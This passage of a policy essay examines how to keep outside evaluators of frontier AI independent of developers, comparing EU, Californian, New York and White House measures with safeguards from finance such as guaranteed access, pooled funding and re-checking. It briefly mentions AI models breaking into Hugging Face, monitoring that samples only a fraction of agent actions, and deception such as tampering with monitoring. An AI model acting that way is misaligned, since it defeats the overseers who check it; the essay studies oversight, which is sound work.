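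A developer would clearly break this promise if it sued an evaluator over a critical report or blocked the evaluator's account. I doubt that it would break the promise by inviting a different evaluator to test its next model. Choosing another evaluator is not a legal or technical measure in the ordinary sense, and the promise is in the code's rules on released models, while evaluators most need the developer's help before release. Companies punished stock analysts in a similar way by not returning their calls, and an AI developer could probably do the same to an evaluator without breaching the code.

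European whistleblower law may help in a narrower set of cases. Since August 2026 it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors as well as employees, extends to the organisations they work for, and treats cancelling a contract early as a possible form of retaliation. If an evaluator's employee told the authorities that a developer had broken the Act, the developer might therefore be unable to cancel the evaluator's contract in response. The law would not help an evaluator who reported only that a model was dangerous, unless the report also revealed a breach. It also wouldn't oblige the developer to renew the contract when it ran out.

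### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report stating to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

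SB 53 doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law does make the commitments in a developer's own framework enforceable. If a developer commits to outside testing before release and skips it, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could legally withdraw access from an evaluator that relied on the commitment.

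SB 53 bans retaliation against a developer's employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. METR's staff aren't covered, because they work for METR. Even covered employees are protected only if they report through certain channels, such as the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and those channels don't include outside evaluators. An employee who took a safety concern to METR therefore probably couldn't rely on SB 53 for protection. This gap matters more now that OpenAI has dismissed three researchers over alleged leaks to METR.

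California officials may influence the field beyond what the law requires. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. For example, if a report had one vague sentence on outside evaluation, officials could accept it or ask who the evaluators were and what they had seen.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so it too relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most such incidents. The Act also creates an office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises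 New York's state-chartered banks. The Act does not give this office resident examiners like those at the largest banks, or require developers to bring in outside evaluators.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft were not among them. The text is two pages long, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its substance. Each company committed to four layers of control:

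1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of whether the controls are "operating as intended".
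4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

In the third layer, an auditor checks whether controls operate as intended but doesn't have to ask whether those controls are adequate. If a developer designs its monitoring system to review 5% of what its AI agents do, and the system reliably does so, the auditor could give it a clean report even if a safe system would have to review nearly everything. When METR criticized Anthropic's risk report, by contrast, it questioned whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

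Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safeguards, agree to a narrow scope and then issue a favourable report. Desai's company, Schellman, sells these assessments and could gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord's wording supports the objection. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business with a developer before they start work, and wants an independent reviewer to check the quality of their work.

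The fourth layer should give an evaluator some protection, since managers can't easily stop bad news from reaching the board. American audit law goes further by having the independent directors appoint the auditor and set the fee. The accord requires those directors only to receive the auditor's reports and oversee the response, so managers could still pick an auditor they expect to be lenient.

#### Deadlines without an audit date

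The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, by 31 December 2026 they will form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they plan to introduce the controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

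Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The other deadlines are in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will check, and the board committee may meet before the auditor has found anything.

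Six companies are also looking for auditors, with less than four weeks to go. Anthropic has a head start because it already works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio. A company starting from nothing may find it easier to hire a large consulting firm that already sells it other services than a small specialist with no other ties to it.

Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Until then, a company that missed a deadline would mostly risk embarrassment. A company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor might face a claim for deception, though it could argue, as S&P did unsuccessfully, that such statements are mere advertising.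 A precise definition of independence would leave less room for dispute.

#### Testing by the federal government

The American government has also expanded its own testing through agreements with developers. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give the government access to their models before release. Officials had renegotiated arrangements from Joe Biden's presidency. The government chooses its own testers, but developers still give it access by agreement rather than under a legal duty.

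A month later Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, that provides for classified tests of AI models. Secrecy makes sense for a test of whether a model can break into military networks, since publishing the questions would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But it also means the public can't tell whether the government's testers were lenient, much as outsiders can't see a bank's confidential rating. In September the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for overseeing frontier models, partly so that Congress could see it while considering its own legislation.

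### What the voluntary standards leave out

Governments, developers and evaluators have each written guidance on outside evaluation. The problems each document focuses on depend largely on who wrote it.

An August 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, describes what member companies do and does not prescribe standards. Outsiders can confirm a developer's own tests, apply different methods, or add expertise that the developer lacks. The forum considers independent judgement important, but says that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary and must first show they can keep it secure. It would also allow a developer's own staff who are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests to do some open-ended assessments. The report leaves questions about how to pay for assessments and share findings for later work.

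In July 2026, government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide explains how to choose existing tests, bring out a model's full ability and score the answers automatically. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents or the interpretation of results, which are central to much of METR's and Apollo's work. Its advice can still help evaluators resist pressure. Evaluators who define what they are measuring in advance and record every change to a test cannot as easily adjust the method later to get a result the developer prefers.

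Evaluators have addressed independence most directly. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, has a formal standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum levels of access, transparency and independence. The Forum's open letter of September 2026 goes into more detail on embedded evaluators. Besides the limits on payment and ownership, the Forum wants each developer to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff. A developer would then find it harder to get a favourable verdict by choosing one friendly evaluator, and readers would learn about disagreements that a single agreed report might hide.

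| Document | Who wrote it | Payment | Ownership | Publication | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Experts working for the Commission | No financial dependence on the developer; free access to released models | No dependence through management | Delays normally limited to 30 business days for released models | Bars "legal or technical retaliation" over released models |
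| Frontier Model Forum's report | The developers' industry body | Left for later work | No rule | Left for later work | No rule |
| International network's guide | Government AI institutes | Outside its technical scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Evaluators and researchers | No payment that depends on the findings | Developers may not own or govern evaluators | Evaluators keep full editorial control | Calls for strong protection against interference |

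The forum's rule against developers owning evaluators would not stop an evaluator's founders from owning shares in Anthropic, though Anthropic's own criteria would. Those shares could be worth much more than any fee, so a complete rule would also have to cover stakes that evaluators and their founders hold in developers.

Accounting firms already work under stricter financial rules. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, bars members from holding shares in a company whose controls they formally examine, and from charging it a fee that depends on the result. Desai describes a new service from the AICPA and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter. A developer that hired an accounting firm under the White House Accord would therefore get an auditor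 bound by enforceable rules on equity and contingent fees. But the developer would still choose and pay the firm, and could replace it the following year.

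## Which of finance's safeguards would work for AI evaluators?

Governments and developers are still deciding how AI evaluation should work, so they can choose which of finance's safeguards to copy. The most promising are guaranteeing evaluators access, having a third party assign and pay them, and re-checking their work, because each makes evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill. Equal disclosure and rotation need more qualified evaluators than the AI field has. Publishing the evidence behind a verdict could help much more than disclosing a conflict of interest, which does little by itself.

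### Where AI evaluation differs from finance

There are few frontier AI developers and few people qualified to evaluate them. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, including roughly 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. An evaluator that loses access to OpenAI or Anthropic can no longer do a large part of the work in its field, whereas a financial analyst shut out by one company can still cover a dozen others.

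Much of what AI evaluators see is also harder to publish than financial information. A company reports its earnings within weeks, but some details of AI models may never be safe to release. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious people, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. In biology, even an evaluator's test questions and answer keys can be dangerous to publish.

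Investors can also check analysts' forecasts every quarter, which lets them estimate the analysts' bias and allow for it. But an AI evaluator's conclusion that a catastrophe is unlikely may go untested for years.

Finally, fund managers pay for financial research because accurate forecasts make them money, but AI evaluators have no such customers. Insurers come closest, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that insurers could pay evaluators. However, some insurers have started to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, and insurance probably suits everyday failures of AI products better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

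### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* also contains the most detailed plan for outside evaluation. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can have in an evaluator's conclusions. Higher levels require more access, more time and stricter independence.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What an evaluator could detect | What it could miss | Independence |
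|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Evaluators disclose conflicts |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas it did not sample; long-running concealment | Cooling-off periods; income from several clients |
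| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Someone other than the developer pays |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Even fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several separate teams, probably with government involvement |

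The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as the best current practice, AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. With heavy investment from developers and others, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. METR later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic under an arrangement with some features of AAL-2, including months of work with internal data, but Anthropic could decline individual requests.

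This plan usefully links confidence to independence. Accenture could not get above AAL-2 at Anthropic while Anthropic pays for its work, however much access it has.

The paper's contributors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would probably get some of the work it recommends. The paper acknowledges that even a basic audit could deter a small company from launching a product. For a company that trains frontier models, though, $1 million is a minor expense.

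### Equal disclosure

Equal disclosure works best when the information will soon be public anyway and outsiders have the resources to use it. Neither condition holds for AI evaluators, who would need money, computing power and staff to benefit from equal access.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the AI Evaluator Forum's proposal that each developer host several evaluators. Developers could object that every extra team makes a leak more likely. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests borrowing methods from company mergers, where a "clean team" studies a rival's confidential data in a secure environment and takes no part in decisions that the data could influence. Different evaluators could also examine different parts of a developer's work, but then they couldn't check one another's conclusions.

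A developer could also post its written answers to one evaluator's questions where the other evaluators could read them, as companies do with loan data. This would take very little effort and make it harder to reward a friendly evaluator with fuller answers, though the developer's staff could still be more helpful to that evaluator in conversation.

### Guaranteed access

Bank examiners can see any record because the law gives them that right and their agencies can punish a bank that refuses. The European Commission now has a similar power over AI models, but private evaluators do not.

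Until they do, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends contracts that state when a developer may restrict or end an evaluator's access, with quick independent mediation if the two disagree. It also recommends "adverse inferences" when a developer refuses access without a good reason. For example, if a developer would not show its monitoring records for a training run, the evaluator could report the run as unmonitored. Company auditors do something similar when they refuse to give a clean opinion on accounts they could not check.

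Evaluators could give developers a reason not to refuse access, without a new law, by drawing adverse inferences from refusals. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back may be reluctant to draw them, so this would probably work better if a common standard required every evaluator to do it.

Governments could also refuse to buy AI for uses such as health and defence from developers that don't submit to audits. This would give developers a financial reason to let evaluators in, though it would have no effect on those that don't sell to governments.

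Even a legal right of access has limits, as the examiners at Goldman Sachs found. A developer's staff might answer only what an AI evaluator with legal powers asked. Protected ways for employees to report concerns would help, especially at OpenAI, where most employees can't easily speak to assessors in private.

Evaluators also need protection from being punished for what they find. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, named the lack of protection against retaliation as a barrier for auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a "safe harbor" that would protect evaluators from lawsuits and account suspensions if they test in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. Developers could promise this without waiting for a law. However, a safe harbor would not oblige a developer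 to give anyone access to its next model.

### Separation from commercial interests

Separating research from investment banking reduced bias because much of the pressure came from the analysts' own firms, which regulators could punish. Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce have no equivalent of an investment banking division to separate from their evaluators. Accenture is more like a bank, because it evaluates Claude while also helping other businesses adopt AI. It could bar the staff who help those businesses from supervising its evaluators or setting their pay.

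*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several rules of this kind:

- Payment does not depend on the result.
- Evaluators keep audits apart from consulting and other services.
- Lead evaluators own no shares directly in the developer, and everyone else on the audit discloses theirs.
- People wait before moving between a developer and an evaluator, in either direction.
- No single client provides a large share of an evaluator's income.
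- Contracts have standard terms, so developers can't shop around for an evaluator that will accept weak ones.

The limit on income from one client would be hard to apply. Other professions often set it at 10% or 15%. An evaluator paid only by frontier developers, in equal amounts, would need at least seven of them as clients to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven willing to pay. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could also work for companies outside frontier AI.

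Strict rules on share ownership and cooling-off periods could exclude many of the best evaluators. Many experts used to work for developers and still own shares, which are hard to sell quickly while a company is private. The paper proposes letting recent employees work on narrow technical questions while someone without their conflicts of interest leads the evaluation.

The lead evaluator could lead in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work. To guard against this, the paper suggests requiring lead evaluators to sign their findings. As in the case of the analyst Charles Grom, a signature would help only if someone could investigate and punish a false one.

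### Assignment and payment by a third body

The Gujarat experiment worked partly because factories had to accept whichever auditor they were assigned. The US Senate's similar plan for credit ratings never took effect, because the SEC did not have to adopt it. An AI version would therefore need a body with the authority to make developers accept the evaluators it chooses.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a fund that would choose and pay evaluators. Leading developers would contribute a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI (for example, 0.05%), and philanthropists could contribute too. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for evaluators, give them a protected way to report interference, and penalise developers that retaliated.

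At the spending levels Koivula and Tlaie used, each leading developer would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. Even the smallest contribution could pay for several AAL-2 audits. By comparison, Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year. The two figures measure slightly different things, but cost does not appear to be the main obstacle to a pooled fund.

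A bigger problem is that the developers would still be paying, though jointly. Koivula and Tlaie also wanted the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to help start the fund. If contributions were voluntary, developers might be less willing to contribute the year after the fund hired severe evaluators. An independent administrator would reduce this pressure, and a compulsory levy would remove the threat to stop paying. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists a levy collected by a regulator as one option. The paper does not choose a funding model because there is little evidence on which works best, but it calls for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

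Stanciuc reports that Anthropic prefers pooled or government money, which makes a fund more likely. But Anthropic hasn't promised to let someone else choose its evaluators, and without that promise, a fund would solve only the payment problem.

Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat because evaluators have different specialities. Perhaps only two organisations could test thoroughly for a particular biological risk. But even a random choice between two would stop the developer from always picking the more lenient one.

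### Re-checking evaluators' work

The PCAOB's inspectors had the skill to judge company audits and the power to punish bad ones. AI evaluators have no comparable overseer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "PCAOB-for-AI", named after the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would set standards for AI evaluators, subject to a government's approval, and inspect their work. It could fine evaluators or withdraw their accreditation. To attract experts, it could pay more than government salaries. Several governments would appoint its board, and many board members would come from outside AI and auditing, to prevent any one government or the AI industry from controlling it.

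The overseer could ask a second team to repeat an evaluation with the same access. If two teams often reached different conclusions from the same evidence, readers would know not to rely too heavily on either.

Inspection works less well when nobody agrees what good work looks like. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, as saying that the field is "still the Wild West" and has no firm standard for sufficient testing. An overseer might check paperwork, which is easy to measure, without checking whether the evaluator's verdict is right, which is harder.

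An overseer could look for some kinds of leniency before the science is settled. It could compare an evaluator's drafts with the published report and ask why any criticism became milder after the developer saw it. It could also check whether the report mentioned any requests the developer refused. Outsiders can rarely do this now because they see only the published report.

The overseer would also have to recruit from the same few hundred people as the evaluators do. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academics and graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills. This would enlarge the field, though some of the trainees might hope to work for a developer later.

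#### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could also license private organisations to verify that AI is safe enough. A government would set a limit on acceptable risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The verifiers would work out how developers could stay within the limit and check that they did. The government could cancel the licence of a verifier that did poor work. This would let technical methods change faster than laws can, and leave the decision about acceptable risk to elected officials.

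Registering with the SEC, a form of licensing, did not free American credit rating agencies from the pressure to please issuers. Licensed AI verifiers would face similar pressure if developers chose and paid them. A licence is therefore most useful when the government also checks the quality of verifiers' work.

Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN made a similar argument in comments to Fathom. He said that people will always suspect an auditor whom the client pays, so someone outside the relationship has to make sure that auditors follow the rules. Brown told Fathom that clients struggle to tell which evaluators are competent. Sullivan and Brown both work for companies that could gain from formal accreditation, but accreditation would also make it easier to remove bad evaluators.

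Some people also propose that developers who submit to audits be protected from certain lawsuits. This could encourage developers to take part, but it would also weaken an important reason for them to prevent harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit. It finds the case for protection strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way the developer could not plausibly have prevented.

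### Disclosing conflicts and evidence

Readers of AI evaluations lack the years of results that help professional investors discount a conflicted analyst's advice. Evaluators should still disclose their conflicts, but readers would learn more from seeing the evidence behind the evaluations.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" developers' safety claims. Cotra's reasons are that nobody has settled on methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. For example, an evaluator can't really test a claim that a company's monitoring is "robust", but it can report how many of 100 simulated attacks the monitoring caught.

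Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, investigating important questions and publishing as much of their evidence as possible. This would have three benefits:

1. Developers could learn in detail how their rivals handle risks. Competitors find it hard to share this privately, for social and legal reasons.
2. Scientists outside the companies could form their own opinions and help to write safety standards. They have less to gain than company employees from fast development.
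3. Readers could judge the evaluators. A developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator if everyone could see how weak its evidence was.

The last benefit could partly make up for the lack of quarterly results. Readers can check whether an evaluator's conclusion follows from its evidence, rather than waiting for a catastrophe to find out whether the evaluator was too lenient.

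*Frontier AI Auditing* also acknowledges that developers' claims are often vague, but puts more emphasis on evaluators who can see confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. The two approaches are compatible because an evaluator could publish most of its evidence while an overseer examined the rest in private.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle to Cotra's proposal, because the most informative evidence is often the most sensitive. Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. After investigating the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, METR published an appendix on its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Publishing evidence about how well a safeguard works is probably easier to justify than publishing evidence about what speeds up AI research, which rivals could use.

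#### Redaction notices

When a developer removes evidence, the evaluator can at least tell readers that evidence was removed, as METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed. METR published two such notices on 5 November 2026. In its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR warned that most of its best evidence was missing. In its review of part of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR said only that it had described all the redactions important to its conclusions. Readers could tell from these notices which document they had to take more on trust.

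Some redactions in the first document were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private. The notices also depend on METR's judgement of what is important, so an evaluator that wanted to please a developer could understate what was missing.

METR's notice also drew attention to the redactions. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about them. A week later White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, for the reasons Anthropic had already given (White, 2026). But White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

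Byrne knew what to ask for, but couldn't make Anthropic provide it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests sending disputes over redactions to an arbitrator or, eventually, a body that sets standards. The arbitrator could read the full report under a confidentiality agreement and decide whether each redaction was justified. Developers might worry about giving one more person access to their secrets, but this would be much less risky than publishing them.

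### Rotation

Rotation has a weak record elsewhere. It did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, and new bank examiners need time to learn how a bank works. Rotation is most likely to help when there are plenty of qualified replacements and they don't need to please their next client. AI evaluation is short of both qualified people and evaluators with that independence.

Koivula and Tlaie recommend replacing a developer's evaluators after a set period, so that evaluators and developer don't grow too close. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by contrast, requires a lead evaluator to stay for several years at AAL-3, one of its higher levels. A developer may also find new evaluators easier to mislead.

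As a compromise, an evaluation organisation could stay with a developer but change the person in charge every few years. Another option is to keep one evaluator and regularly replace a second that checks its work. Both would preserve some knowledge, but changing only the person in charge would not help if the whole organisation depended on the developer. Rotating organisations would make more sense once the field has grown.

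### What a critical report could cost an evaluator

An example shows how some of these safeguards would change an evaluator's incentives. Suppose an evaluator values future access to a developer at 100. It thinks it has a 30% chance of losing that access if it publishes a critical report, and no chance if it publishes a favourable one. Publishing the critical report therefore carries an expected loss of 30 (0.3 × 100).

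Suppose also that if a developer wants to retaliate but can't or won't exclude the evaluator, it cooperates slowly instead. It might answer questions late or send junior staff to meetings. The evaluator then loses 40.

- **Guaranteed access.** The developer can't exclude the evaluator, but there is still a 30% chance that it will cooperate slowly. The expected cost falls to 12 (0.3 × 40).
- **Random assignment.** A third body chooses among four evaluators, and the developer must accept its choice. The evaluator has a 25% chance of getting the next job whatever it writes, so it can suffer from slow cooperation only a quarter of the time. The expected cost is 3 (0.25 × 0.3 × 40).
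- **Public notice of withdrawal.** A developer that ends an evaluator's access must announce this and explain why. Suppose the likely embarrassment cuts the chance of exclusion from 30% to 10%, and the developer cooperates slowly in the other 20% of cases. The expected cost is 18 (0.1 × 100 + 0.2 × 40).

| Arrangement | Expected cost of exclusion | Expected cost of slow cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
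| No safeguard | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Guaranteed access | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Random assignment | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Public notice of withdrawal | 10 | 8 | 18 |

If the evaluator valued publishing its honest opinion at 20, it would soften the report without a safeguard but publish the criticism under any of the three. If it lost 60 instead of 40 from slow cooperation, its total loss from publishing the criticism would be 18 with guaranteed access, 4.5 with random assignment and 22 with public notice, so public notice would no longer be enough.

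Random assignment has the lowest cost partly because the evaluator no longer expects to work with the same developer every time, so its access to this developer is worth only 25 on average. It could make up the difference if the third body also assigned it to other developers. The result also depends on the developer having no veto. If the developer could reject the evaluator whenever it wanted to retaliate, the expected cost would rise to 7.5 (0.25 × 0.3 × 100). OpenAI's right to approve each person Transluce sends could work as a partial veto, though there are good security reasons for it.

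A public notice rule would also need to cover agreements that a developer doesn't renew. Otherwise, a developer could let a six-week agreement run out without telling the public. But METR let developers leave quietly for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and developers might be less willing to join a voluntary evaluation without that option. A notice rule would therefore work best where developers have to take part, or where refusing to take part would look worse than leaving.

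None of the three safeguards stops a developer from limiting what the evaluator can examine. If the developer allows tests of a finished model but keeps its monitoring records private, the evaluator may miss a problem that would have led to a critical report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting evaluators widen their investigation as they learn more, and requiring them to list in their reports what they left out and why, including any access the developer refused.
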